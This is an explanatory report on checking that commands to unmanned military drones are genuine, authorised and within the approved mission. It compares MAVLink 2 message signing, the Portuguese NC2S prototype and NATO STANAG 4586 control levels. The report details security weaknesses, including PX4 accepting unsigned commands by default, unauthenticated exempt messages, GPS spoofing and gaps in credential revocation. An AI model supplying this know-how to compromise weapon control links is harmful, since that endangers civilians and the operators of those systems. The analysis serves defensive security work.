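# Checking that commands to autonomous military systems match the approved mission

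## How orders reach unmanned weapons and what can go wrong on the way

An unmanned weapon is an armed vehicle or munition with nobody aboard. Examples include armed drones, robot boats, armed ground vehicles and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they dive onto a target. These weapons act on commands, which are instructions sent by a person or by software. Before the mission, an authorized person approves a set of limits called the mission parameters. These typically include an area, a time window, the permitted targets and a maximum number of weapon releases. Checking a command against the approved mission means establishing, before the weapon obeys, that the command is genuine, that its sender is allowed to give it and that obeying it would keep the weapon within those limits. The purpose is to prevent unintended engagements, meaning uses of force against people or objects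 that the operators did not mean to attack.

The number of such machines is growing. By late November 2026 the US Army had received nearly 1,500 Launched Effects, small drones that troops launch from aircraft, vehicles or the ground, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* put the Trump administration's request for expanding drone production at $53.6 billion. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the US services, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command was still a plan in early December. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) described a 30 November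 memo that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the President a candidate for commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operation. The President can create the command under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need an act of Congress, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Support in the annual defence bill looks tenuous, according to the headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

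### From the commander to the weapon

Suppose a commander wants an enemy's air-defence radars out of action before dawn so that friendly aircraft can cross a valley. The order starts as speech or writing. In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, the columnist Joey Gagnard argues that a commander who sends out an autonomous machine delegates control to it but keeps command, and with it responsibility for whatever happens. One of his sample orders is "Identify and destroy targets in [defined area]", which he reserves for heavy fighting where no civilians are present. The order doesn't state that condition. Only the commander's own understanding or a briefing supplies it, so a machine that received just the sample sentence would lack it. The commander can also be wrong, for instance about where the radars were last night, and every later step will then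 pass the error along.

Staff officers turn the order into a mission plan that specifies coordinates, times, a route, permitted target types, a weapon load and protected sites such as hospitals. They use planning software and may also use a language model (an AI system that reads and produces text) to draft the version that the vehicle will read. A planner can mistype a grid reference or load last week's list of protected sites. Software can convert coordinates wrongly, and anyone with access to the planning files can deliberately change them. Mistakes at this step are hard to catch later because the vehicle checks its commands against the plan, so a drone given the wrong boundary will enforce that boundary.

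Software may eventually initiate actions as well as translate orders. An April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current systems, so both statements can be true.

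The plan then goes to the ground control station, the equipment operators use to send commands to the vehicle. Its computer turns a click on a map into a coded message. An operator can choose the wrong vehicle from a menu, or act on a display that lags behind the vehicle's real position. A colleague at another desk, or someone who has got into the station's network, may be able to send commands too. A fault or malicious program in the station can also change a message after the operator approves it but before the radio transmits it, so the vehicle receives a different command from the one on the screen.

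The message travels from the station by radio, either directly to the vehicle or through a satellite or aircraft that relays it. Each relay adds another computer that can mishandle the message. Hills and interference can delay or destroy it. An enemy can jam the frequency, try to send its own commands, or record a genuine command and retransmit it later.

The onboard computer combines the message with data from the vehicle's sensors. A drone needs its own position to navigate to a coordinate, so a false position fix can send it to the wrong place even when the order is correct. Recognition software can mistake a lorry with a mast for a radar vehicle. Anyone who loads software or mission files onto the drone before take-off can change how it interprets every later command.

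In the last step, the onboard computer sends the weapon target data and a release signal. Many guided weapons then steer themselves using coordinates or a seeker, a sensor in the nose that follows the target. The seeker can lock onto something else nearby. If the weapon has no radio link of its own, nobody can correct the order after release.

Orders to unmanned weapons can go wrong without any enemy action. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the list of failure causes in the first US directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012. The list includes human error, failures of interaction between human and machine, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding errors, all of which come before enemy cyber attacks.

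### Remote control, supervised autonomy and autonomy

How long an order has to stay right depends on how much the vehicle decides for itself. *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026) sorts unmanned systems by who makes the decision at the moment of action. Under remote control, a distant human decides, even if software keeps the aircraft level. An autonomous system reads its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a programmed goal. Under supervised autonomy, which lies between remote control and full autonomy, the vehicle can select and attack targets itself while an operator watches and can step in. The paper separates all of these from automatic systems, such as a proximity fuse, which run a fixed routine when something triggers them.

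American policy mainly distinguishes weapons by whether an operator picks the targets. According to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has picked, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

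Unmanned machines mix these modes, often within one flight. Annett and colleagues point out that an aircraft with a remote pilot may fly itself during transit, and that an autonomous vessel may receive new tasks by radio. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. By Just Security's account, however, the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal, and used onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets. Full autonomy in a narrow form predates the current debate about it. The Israeli Harpy has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s.

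For some drones, policy determines the operating mode. Anduril's Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission cycle alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack or abort. If a software setting keeps such a drone waiting for consent, a command to change that setting needs at least as much scrutiny as a command to fire.

A drone under remote control receives a constant stream of small commands. When one is wrong, the pilot sees the aircraft drift on the video and corrects it within seconds, if the link works and the pilot is looking. A false weapon-release command is the exception, because one message is enough to do the damage. So each message has to be checked individually, and fast enough not to interfere with flying.

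When a machine receives one order and then acts for hours, the pilot has no later commands to correct. Checking the order on receipt reveals very little about whether the machine's actions will still match the approved mission hours later. The vehicle therefore has to store the mission's limits and keep comparing its own actions with them. It also needs a rule for when it cannot stay within those limits, which is why the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for a weapon in that position to end the engagement or seek further input from the operator.

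An order can become outdated while a weapon is on its way to the target. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The order was genuine, came from a proper authority and described the battlefield correctly, but the formation that the commander approved as a target no longer exists. It is unclear whether the commander's judgement would still cover the attack if the drones searched the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

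Autonomy lets one operator run many vehicles, where each used to need its own pilot. The Cipher Brief counts this as a benefit, and for the commander it is. But it also means that fewer people watch each vehicle, so automatic checks have to catch more of what a pilot would once have noticed.

### What each check compares

Authentication checks that a command comes from a known sender, is unaltered and is not an old message sent again. Authorisation checks that a known sender is allowed to give that command. A parameter check compares a command, or the vehicle's resulting action, with the mission parameters. Commander's intent is the purpose and end state that the commander wants an order to achieve.

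Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorisation determines what that user may do. The two are easy to confuse because a failed log-in looks much the same to a user in either case. A video analyst with a valid account passes authentication but should not be authorised to steer the aircraft. Parameter checks are also needed because an authorised pilot could still steer the aircraft across the boundary.

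For these three checks, the computer can compare the message with a cryptographic key, a list of permissions or a set of limits that it has on record. Intent is only partly on record. Staffs write down a purpose, such as "so that friendly aircraft can cross the valley", but this is not a quantity that a drone can test an attack order against.

### One mission and eight orders

This report uses the same imaginary mission to compare the checks. An armed surveillance drone may operate in an area of 10 by 6 km between 04:00 and 06:00. It may attack only air-defence radar vehicles and may release at most two weapons. It may not attack anything within 500 m of a listed protected site, so each isolated site in the area rules out attacks in a circle of about 0.8 km² of the total 60 km². The drone can fly a route by itself, or its crew can steer it from a ground control station. Each attack starts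 with an attack order.

Eight orders reach it, or appear to:

- (A) An outsider forges an attack order and transmits it.
- (B) An outsider transmits a recording of an earlier, genuine order.
- (C) A station that may only watch the drone's video sends a steering order.
- (D) The drone's own crew sends it to a point 3 km outside the area.
- (E) The crew orders an attack on a grid reference, and software alters one digit of it. The new point is still inside the area.
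- (F) The crew orders an attack on good evidence, but the radio link and the position fix fail before the drone fires, and the evidence lapses.
- (G) An attack order lies within every limit, but a clinic that is on no list has opened beside the target.
- (H) An attack order lies within every limit, but the officer who sends it knows that the radar vehicle's crew has surrendered.

Authentication deals with orders A and B, authorisation with C, and a parameter check with D. The rest are harder to check. The boundary gives little protection against order E. If the kilometres digit changes by one, the aim point moves by a kilometre. For a target at a random place in the area, a one-kilometre shift along the long side leaves the new point inside the boundary nine times in ten. Whether anything else catches the error depends on where along the path the digit changed.

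Order F was sound when the crew gave it. The drone can no longer confirm its position or contact anyone, but the order stored in its memory still appears just as valid as before.

In order G, the drone correctly applies the 500 m rule to an outdated list. Protected places are sometimes next to military ones. NDTV mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. It gives no cause, so the case does not show that a faulty list was to blame.

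In order H, nothing on the path has failed. The officer has the authority to order attacks, the vehicle is of a permitted type, and the message arrives intact, but the law of war forbids the attack because the people in the vehicle have surrendered.

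## Authentication: whether a command is genuine, unaltered and current

A radio receiver picks up anything that arrives on its frequency in the right format. So the drone in the example mission can't tell from the signal alone whether an attack order comes from its crew or from an outsider (order A). A recording of a genuine order (order B) contains the same bits as the original. To reject both, the drone needs each message to carry something that only a holder of the right key could have produced, and something that expires.

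### Authentication codes and digital signatures

A message authentication code is a short number, or tag, calculated from a message and a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender calculates the tag with a fixed mathematical function and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation on the message that arrives and compares the two tags. Changing even one bit of the message changes the tag unpredictably, so a person without the key can't produce a valid tag for a new or altered order. A match proves that someone with the key made the tag for exactly this message, but not which key holder it was, because anyone who can check a tag can also make one.

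To use digital signatures, a sender keeps a private key that makes them and hands out a public key that can only check them. A drone that carries only its commander's public key can verify orders, but someone who captures it will find nothing inside that could be used to forge them. After an unintended engagement, investigators can use the signature to establish whose private key signed the order, whereas a tag made with a shared key could have come from either end of the link. Neither method proves that a particular person sent the order.

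Signatures take more computing time and radio capacity than authentication codes. In a forum post, *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a developer reported 509 microseconds to sign one command with a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, against 1.1 microseconds to compute an authentication code for one telemetry packet. The developer ran the test on a server-class processor, so a flight computer may be slower. Half a millisecond hardly matters to a pilot, but the time needed to send the signature could. At about 4.6 kilobytes, it would occupy a radio carrying 5 kilobits per second for more than seven seconds, compared with a tenth of a second for an ordinary 64-byte elliptic-curve signature. A common compromise is to use signatures only when two devices connect and prove their identities, and to protect each later message with an authentication code computed with a temporary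 shared key.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, but alone it doesn't prove who sent the message, whether anyone changed it or when it was written. A receiver can decrypt almost any string of bits into something, and with some common ciphers an altered message decrypts to a slightly different order instead of obvious nonsense. An encrypted order also still decrypts if someone records it and sends it again. Authenticated encryption combines secrecy with an authentication tag. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, a guide from the makers of a widely used open-source autopilot, lists authenticated encryption as one of two ways to secure a drone's link. The other is to sign messages and leave them readable.

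### Old messages sent again

An order that is recorded and sent again still has a valid tag, because the crew made the tag. One remedy is for the sender to number its messages and the receiver to refuse any message whose number isn't higher than the highest so far. Such a counter needs no clock, but both ends have to remember their place after a restart. It also can't show how old an order is. If a relay holds an order for ten minutes and no newer one arrives first, the receiver will still accept it.

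A timestamp shows a command's age if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. The authentication tag has to cover the number or timestamp, whichever is used. Otherwise an outsider could put a new number or timestamp on an old command.

The receiver can also send a random number, called a challenge, which the sender must include in the authenticated reply. This shows, without relying on clocks, that the sender wrote the reply after receiving the challenge, but it requires an extra round trip.

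### How MAVLink 2 signs a message

MAVLink is a message format that many small drones and ground stations share. Its second version lets the sender add 13 bytes to each packet, which MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies. A flag in the packet's header announces the addition, and software that can't handle the flag must drop the packet. The 13 bytes hold three fields:

- Link ID (1 byte). This identifies the channel that carried the packet. A station may reach the drone over Wi-Fi and a slower telemetry radio at once. The receiver keeps a separate record of the latest timestamp for each sender on each link, so packets on the slow link don't look old beside those on the fast one.
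- Timestamp (6 bytes). This counts steps of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015. It must rise with every packet on a link, so it doubles as a counter. Six bytes are enough for 89 years.
- Signature (6 bytes). The sender places a 32-byte secret key in front of the header, payload, checksum, link ID and timestamp, and runs the whole string through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits. The first 48 bits become the tag.

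Despite its name, the last field is an authentication code, because both ends hold the same key. It is simpler than HMAC, which is the standard way to build such a code from a hash function like SHA-256 and uses the key twice.

The receiver should discard a signed packet if the tag doesn't match, if the timestamp is older than that of the previous packet from the same sender and link, or if the timestamp is more than a minute behind the receiver's own time.

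A 48-bit tag has 2<sup>48</sup> possible values, so a blind guess succeeds about once in 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> tries. At 100 tries a second, trying every value would take roughly 90,000 years. Over the two hours of the example mission, the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 390 million. Order A therefore fails for practical purposes, as long as the key is random. MAVLink also lets users generate the key from a typed phrase, and these odds don't apply if the phrase is easy to guess.

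Order B is a recording with a valid tag but an old timestamp. The outsider can't update the timestamp without invalidating the tag, and the crew's station has since sent newer packets, so the drone discards the order.

This protection is weaker just after a restart, when a drone may not know the time. Under MAVLink's guidance, a system should save its timestamp regularly, ideally once a minute, and restart from the saved value or the system clock, whichever is later. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* describes an autopilot that saves the time only when someone installs a key and at an orderly shutdown. Most users just pull out the battery, so the saved time usually dates from when the key was installed. Until such a drone gets the right time from its clock, satellites or a newer signed message, it has little basis for recognising an old command.

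The one-minute allowance also lets a genuine attack order pass as current when it arrives 50 seconds late, provided nothing newer has come in on that link. In those 50 seconds, a lorry moving at 36 km/h travels 500 m.

Strict ordering can also make a receiver discard genuine packets, because some networks deliver them out of sequence. A thread on ArduPilot's forum, *Dropping signed packets on transports that don't guarantee packet order*, discusses a proposal to accept packets up to about 10 seconds out of date. One participant considered reordering acceptable on wired links but thought it safer to keep discarding late packets on wireless ones.

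### Signing is available but off by default

MAVLink version 2 offers optional message signing, but papers on drone security often describe the protocol as having no authentication, which is true only of version 1. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025), for example, lists MAVLink among insecure protocols that "lack authentication and encryption mechanisms". The paper is right that MAVLink lacks encryption.

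Turning on message signing takes some work. According to MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)*, developers must write the code that saves the key and timestamp and decides which unsigned messages to accept. ArduPilot, the other big open-source autopilot, supports signing, but the user has to create a key and load it into the vehicle. Signing still doesn't protect USB connections or any port that uses MAVLink version 1, according to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*.

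PX4 went without message signing for years. In the forum post *Message Signing In PX4*, a user named John noted that developers had merged none of the proposed changes, including one that had been waiting since 2021. When signing was added, it was disabled by default, according to an earlier edition of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. PX4's release notes say version 1.18 aligned the feature with the MAVLink standard, so any ground station that supports signing can now use it. The default is still effectively the same, because the autopilot accepts every message when there is no key on its memory card. The PX4 project says this is intentional, for development and testing, and leaves securing the link to whoever builds the finished drone.

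The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treated the unsigned default as a vulnerability. Its advisory of 31 March, *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 because anyone who can reach an unsigned link can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone's computer. The entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), gives it 9.3 on a newer version of the scale. These scores measure how serious the flaw is once somebody can reach the link, not how many drones fly without signing. CISA had received no reports of public exploitation. The advisory lists the defence industry among the affected sectors and recommends turning on signing for every link except USB.

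Order A therefore succeeds on a PX4 drone without a key. PX4 also has nothing to check the first key against, so it accepts one from anyone who can reach a link. PX4's guide recommends installing that key over a trusted connection, such as a USB cable, before the drone uses any other connection. According to the guide, nobody has audited PX4's implementation, although the signing protocol was audited when its designers drafted it.

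Some messages are accepted without a signature even when a key is in place. They include the heartbeat, which announces that a device is present, and reports on the state of the radio. Warnings about nearby aircraft can also be exempt. PX4's hardening guide lists them as exempt on all links, while PX4's signing guide exempts them only on links set up for a traffic receiver. This exemption is riskier, because an outsider who can't forge an order may still be able to send a false warning and make the drone swerve to avoid an aircraft that doesn't exist.

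### A 400-millisecond window on a slow radio

Rebolo and colleagues built a stricter system, NC2S, as a prototype for the Portuguese Army. It wraps each MAVLink packet in an NC2S message. Proxy programs beside the station's software and the vehicle's software add and remove the wrapping, so neither the station software (Mission Planner) nor the autopilot needs changes. When two devices connect, they check each other's certificates, which are signed records linking an identity to a public key. They then compare clocks and derive two temporary keys, one for each direction. Every later message consists of a type byte, the payload, an 8-byte timestamp and a 16-byte HMAC.

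| | MAVLink 2 signing | NC2S |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes added to each packet | 13 | 25 |
| Odds of one blind guess | 1 in 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1 in 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Who holds the key | In PX4, every device that exchanges messages with the drone | The two devices on one link |
| Time allowance | 1 minute | 400 ms |

The separate keys for each link in NC2S probably add more security than the longer tag, since guessing a 48-bit tag by radio is already infeasible. A key stolen from one link doesn't work on the others.

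The 400 ms time window is hard to reconcile with the delays measured in testing, and the paper does not explain how the system worked despite them. Rebolo and colleagues tested the system over Wi-Fi and over HR-5000H tactical radios. Round trips by radio averaged 839 ms when they started from one end and 968 ms from the other. Half of that is 420 to 484 ms, which exceeds the limit, and the paper puts the one-way delay of its key-renewal messages at about 0.4 seconds. Delays also varied by around 55 ms when the radio carried little traffic and by up to 780 ms when it was overloaded. Taken literally, the limit should have made the receiver discard a large share of the radio messages. Yet the paper reports a mean loss of 1.29 per cent from the commander's terminal to the ground station and no more than 0.31 per cent on the other paths.

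The problem did not affect the vehicle itself in these tests, because only the links between the commander and the stations ran over the tactical radios. The station steered the vehicle over Wi-Fi, where a message took 3 to 5 ms, well within a 400 ms window. The paper recommends keeping the vehicle's link off the tactical radios, mainly because its telemetry needs about 32 kilobits per second and the radio carried at most 5.

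The clock comparison is the most likely explanation for the commander's link, though this is a guess. According to the paper, the comparison also sets "the baseline for timestamp validation". If that baseline includes the link's usual delay, the window applies only to deviations from that delay, and 55 ms of variation fits easily. The loss figures would look equally good if the testers had counted every message that arrived, including any that the time check then rejected.

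A designer who needs to send orders over such a radio can widen the window to, say, two seconds. Exact repeats still won't get through, because NC2S also discards duplicates. The receiver then has to store two seconds' worth of messages, which is very little data at a few hundred bits per second. However, a delayed order can be up to two seconds old when the vehicle carries it out, which is bad for steering but harmless for an order to photograph a bridge.

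The allowance could also depend on what the order does. If a strict window rejects a genuine abort order for arriving half a second late, the attack continues. It makes sense to accept older messages for stopping than for firing, because obeying an old abort order at worst ends the mission, while obeying an old attack order can kill the wrong people. For weapon release, the drone could issue a challenge and wait for the reply. This adds roughly 0.9 seconds on these radios, which is tolerable if the target is a parked radar vehicle but much less so if it is moving.

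Clocks also drift apart. Rebolo and colleagues assume that the devices keep their clocks close enough together, but the only clock comparison they describe happens when two devices connect. Two cheap quartz clocks that each err by 20 parts per million in opposite directions diverge by about 0.14 seconds an hour, and would use up the 400 ms in under three hours. Reconnecting would fix this, but connecting the commander to a station took about 16 seconds over the tactical radio, against 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi. Little of that delay came from the cryptography, since processing a message took less than 3 ms, and the rest came from the radio.

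### What a valid tag leaves open

A drone will accept orders from a captured ground station as genuine because the station still holds valid keys. Rebolo and colleagues note that the encryption built into military radios protects the link but can't stop a captured station from transmitting. In NC2S the commander can revoke the station's access, but this takes effect only once the revocation reaches the drone. PX4 has no equivalent in flight, because it blocks any change of key while the drone is armed (its motors are enabled). This prevents an intruder from replacing the key in mid-air, but it also prevents the crew from replacing a stolen one.

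Malicious software on a station has much the same effect, because the station will compute a valid tag for any command the software gives it. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* that in 2011 a virus got into the systems for Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base and recorded the pilots' keystrokes. They describe it as logging keys, not sending orders, but it was at the point where a pilot's input enters the system, before any tag exists to protect that input.

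False navigation signals bypass the command link. A drone usually works out its position from satellite signals, which a tag on the crew's orders does not authenticate. Shrestha and colleagues point out that civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and that a receiver can accept false ones as real. Suppose false signals cause the drone to calculate its position as 3 km west of where it really is. A genuine order to fly to a grid reference then takes it 3 km too far east, and a boundary check that relies on the same position also fails. The crew may not notice, because the drone reports the false position to them. The survey attributes the loss of an American RQ-170 drone to jamming and false GPS signals. That account rests largely on Iranian claims, so it is weak evidence about military receivers, but the weakness of civilian receivers doesn't depend on it.

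Orders D, G and H pass authentication because they come from people who hold the right keys, arrive unaltered and have current timestamps. The tag calculation doesn't take into account the mission boundary, the clinic beside the target or the surrender of the radar vehicle's crew. Order F passes because the drone checks the tag only once, on arrival, before the evidence lapses.

Whether the check catches the changed digit in order E depends on where the change happened. In NC2S, the tag protects the order only between the two proxies, so the check catches a digit changed there, for example by a faulty relay. If Mission Planner alters the coordinate before passing it on, the proxy computes a valid tag for the wrong place. A change on board, after the vehicle's proxy has removed the tag, also goes unnoticed.

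Order C also passes, because it comes from a real station with a real key. In NC2S, each link has its own keys, so the drone can identify which station sent the order. Under PX4's scheme, the drone can confirm only that the sender holds the shared key. PX4 warns that any device with that key can sign messages under any other device's ID. A station authorized only to watch the video could therefore send a steering order in the name of the crew's station, and a list of who may steer would do little to prevent this.

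## Authorisation: whether this sender may give this order

To reject order C, the steering order from a station that is only allowed to watch video, the drone needs a record of what each station is allowed to do, to which vehicle and until when. These permissions change much more often than identities. A station can keep the same name and key for months, while its permission to steer a particular drone may last a single mission or only ten minutes.

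### NATO's five levels of control

STANAG 4586 is a NATO agreement on the messages that pass between control stations and drones. Its purpose is to let one country's station work with another country's aircraft. The third edition, NATO's *STANAG 4586 (ED. 3), STANDARDIZATION AGREEMENT* (2012), keeps a scheme of five "levels of interoperability", which NATO defines as follows:

- Level 1: receiving the drone's sensor data indirectly, through someone else's system.
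- Level 2: receiving sensor data directly from the drone.
- Level 3: controlling and monitoring the payload, which means whatever the drone carries for its mission, such as cameras or weapons.
- Level 4: controlling and monitoring the aircraft, except for launch and recovery.
- Level 5: controlling and monitoring launch and recovery.

From level 3 up, a station can have control, monitoring or both. A level 4 station with only monitoring receives the aircraft's speed and engine state but can't steer it.

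The levels are independent in the third edition, so permission to fly the aircraft does not include permission to use its payload. But FAS's *Interoperability Levels*, a briefing slide, defines level 4 as level 3 plus control of the aircraft, and NATO's guidance on the standard describes level 5 as including level 4. This discrepancy is serious for an armed drone because weapon commands belong to level 3. If each level includes the one below, every station that may fly the drone may also fire its weapons without separate permission. An officer who writes "level 4" in a mission order therefore needs to know which definition the station's software uses.

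Level 3 permissions can also differ between payload stations, which are numbered positions on the aircraft. An operator who controls the camera on station 1 has no right to control the weapon on station 2. However, whoever controls the aircraft can take over a payload from another control station by requesting it, so flying and firing are less separate than the definitions suggest.

To gain control, a station sends a request that states what level of control it wants and over which part of the drone. If another station already has control, the vehicle's side must refuse unless the request is marked as an override. The request has fields for the drone, the payload and the type of control station, but none for a signature or other proof that the sender is entitled to override.

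The standard also requires each control station to check that its messages fit its authorised level before sending them. This catches an operator's mistake at a station that works properly. A captured or faulty station may skip this check, so the drone needs its own, based on a permission that the station can't create for itself.

### A credential for one station and one vehicle

NC2S, the Portuguese Army prototype, supplies such a permission. Rebolo and colleagues separate identity from authority by giving each device two kinds of signed record. The certificate, which an offline authority issues, covers identity but doesn't state what the device may do. That is the job of the credential, which the tactical commander signs for one connection between two devices. It contains:

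- the type of link, such as station to vehicle (1 byte)
- the public keys of the device that opens the connection and the device that accepts it (32 bytes each)
- a text string that stands for the permitted operations (variable length)
- the start and expiry times (8 bytes each)
- the commander's signature over all of these fields.

The two public keys tie the credential to one station and one drone, so another station can't use a copy of it, and the original station can't use it to control a different drone. Changing the permissions or the expiry time invalidates the signature.

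When a station connects and presents its credential, the drone checks six things:

1. The drone has a correctly signed, unexpired list of revoked credentials in its memory.
2. The link type fits this connection.
3. The commander's signature is valid.
4. The current time lies between the start and expiry times.
5. The two public keys match the two devices on this connection.
6. The credential is not on the list of revoked ones.

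The drone then checks every message that arrives over the connection. Before the mission, the commander loads each device with a policy file that lists the message types each permission string allows. NATO's levels inspired the permission categories. In the example mission, the video station's credential would allow monitoring only. The station's steering order would carry a valid authentication code, but the drone would discard it because the policy file would not list steering messages under monitoring.

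So NC2S can stop order C on two conditions. The first is that the drone checks the right type. The type byte of an NC2S message may show only that the message contains a MAVLink packet, which has its own type. A drone that checked only the outer type could not distinguish a steering order from any other MAVLink packet. The paper refers only to the message's "type", without specifying which one.

The other condition is that the policy file is intact. The commander's signature covers the permission string but not the file that defines what the string permits. Anyone who can edit the file on the drone can make "monitoring" include steering, and every credential will remain valid. Signing the file as well would close this gap.

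The evidence that these checks work is mostly reasoning about the design. Rebolo and colleagues go through the common attacks and explain why each should fail, in a security evaluation they call "informal". Their experiments measured speed, message loss and processing time, and they report no trial in which a station tried to exceed its permissions.

### Revoking permissions and handing over control

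A commander can withdraw permissions through two lists. The certificate revocation list removes a device from the whole network, for instance after an enemy captures it. The offline authority issues this list at the commander's request. The credential revocation list cancels individual permissions, and the commander signs it directly. A device that receives either list checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the list is newer than its stored copy. If the list passes, the device replaces the old copy, sends the new one to its neighbours and closes any connection the list cancels.

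NC2S offers two ways to transfer a drone from one station to another. To cut off the old station entirely, the commander revokes its credential and has the new station connect with a new one. If both stations are already connected, the commander can issue new credentials that raise one station to control and lower the other to monitoring, while keeping the existing connections and keys.

Rebolo and colleagues timed both methods with four computers: one for the commander, two for the stations and one for a simulated vehicle. They repeated each case seven times. As in their other tests, only the commander's links used the tactical radio.

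| Handover method | Wi-Fi throughout | Radio between commander and stations |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke, then connect the new station | 275–304 ms | 1.20–1.82 s |
| Change both stations' permissions | 49–87 ms | 0.97–1.84 s |

Each handover has two steps. The lower figure in each range assumes that they overlap completely, and the upper figure assumes that one follows the other. Both figures come from average times, not the fastest and slowest runs, so a single handover can take longer. The difference between the two figures in the top row is the time for revocation alone, about 29 ms over Wi-Fi and 0.62 seconds with the radio.

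Over Wi-Fi, changing permissions is three to six times as fast as revoking. Over the slow radio link, it is barely faster, because the commander has to send an update for each station. A commander on a slow radio can therefore choose between the two methods based on how much access the old station should keep.

These times exclude the operator's delay, which the researchers did not measure. An operator who takes three seconds to find the right button adds more delay than either method does. The radio figures also seem to be for a new station that is already connected to the commander, since making that connection takes about 16 seconds.

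A handover can leave a drone with no controller or with two. If the revocation takes effect before the new station connects, nobody can steer for a second or more. If the commander changes permissions instead, the new station's update may arrive first, and both stations then have control until the old station's update arrives. The paper describes no rule on the vehicle to prevent this. NATO's standard requires the vehicle's side to refuse a second controller unless it overrides the first. For weapons, it would be safer to lower the old station's permissions first and accept a short gap in control.

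The faster method has another weakness. The old station's previous credential, which allows control, may not have expired, and the commander hasn't revoked it. None of the six checks tests whether a newer credential exists for the same station. As the paper describes them, the checks would let the old station reconnect with its former permissions. The commander could prevent this by revoking the previous credential too, or the drone could reject any credential issued before the latest one for that station.

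Whether a revocation reaches a drone also depends on its route. In the NC2S design, the commander's terminal connects to stations, and the stations connect to vehicles. If a drone is connected to only one station, news that this station has lost its rights apparently has to pass through the station itself, which may not forward the list if it has been captured. Connecting the drone to a second station beforehand would provide another path.

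### Ten minutes or six hours

An enemy who captures a station may also jam the commander's radio, so that the drone never receives the revocation list. Because the drone can't distinguish a blocked revocation from no revocation, it keeps accepting the station's orders until the credential expires.

Giving permissions a short lifetime limits the damage a captured station can do, but makes the crew more dependent on the radio. Jamming that blocks a revocation also blocks renewals, so an honest crew loses its permissions as quickly as a captured station does.

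| | 10-minute credential | 6-hour credential |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time a captured station keeps its permissions if no revocation arrives | 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| Longest time an honest crew keeps its permissions if no renewal arrives | 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| Renewals during the two-hour example mission | at least 11 | none |
| Share of a 4 kbit/s radio's time spent on renewals, per connection | about 0.12% | about 0.003% |

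The last row is an estimate from the field sizes in the paper. A credential with a short permission string and a typical 64-byte signature takes up about 150 bytes, and the NC2S wrapping adds 25. The commander sends one copy for the station and one for the vehicle, a total of 350 bytes. This takes 0.7 seconds at 4 kilobits per second, a realistic rate for the tactical radio.

A single connection can easily support credentials that expire after ten minutes. If 40 connections share one radio channel, renewing these credentials would take about 5 per cent of the channel's time. Renewing one-minute credentials would take nearly half, leaving little room for orders.

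Even ten minutes is enough to send two attack orders, which would use up both weapon releases the example mission allows. Expiry also does nothing until the commander notices the capture, because the NC2S terminal automatically renews credentials that are about to expire. At the other extreme, a six-hour credential that starts at 03:30 stays valid until 09:30, three and a half hours after the example mission ends. A commander can avoid this by setting the expiry to the end of the mission, plus enough time to bring the drone home.

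The revocation list has its own expiry time. Suppose credentials last six hours but the list lasts only ten minutes, and jamming blocks the next list. The drone then rejects every new credential, because the first of the six checks fails. However, the paper doesn't describe an expired list as a reason to close existing connections. A captured station could therefore stay connected while its replacement can't connect, unless the replacement can deliver a fresh list first.

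Subordinate commanders in NC2S can pass credentials on but can't issue them. If the commander's terminal were lost or jammed, every station would therefore lose its permissions within ten minutes, given ten-minute credential lifetimes. Rebolo and colleagues propose letting subordinate commanders sign credentials within set limits. This would keep missions running, but it would also give an enemy more terminals to capture and use to grant permissions. NC2S already requires only one commander's signature for any permission.

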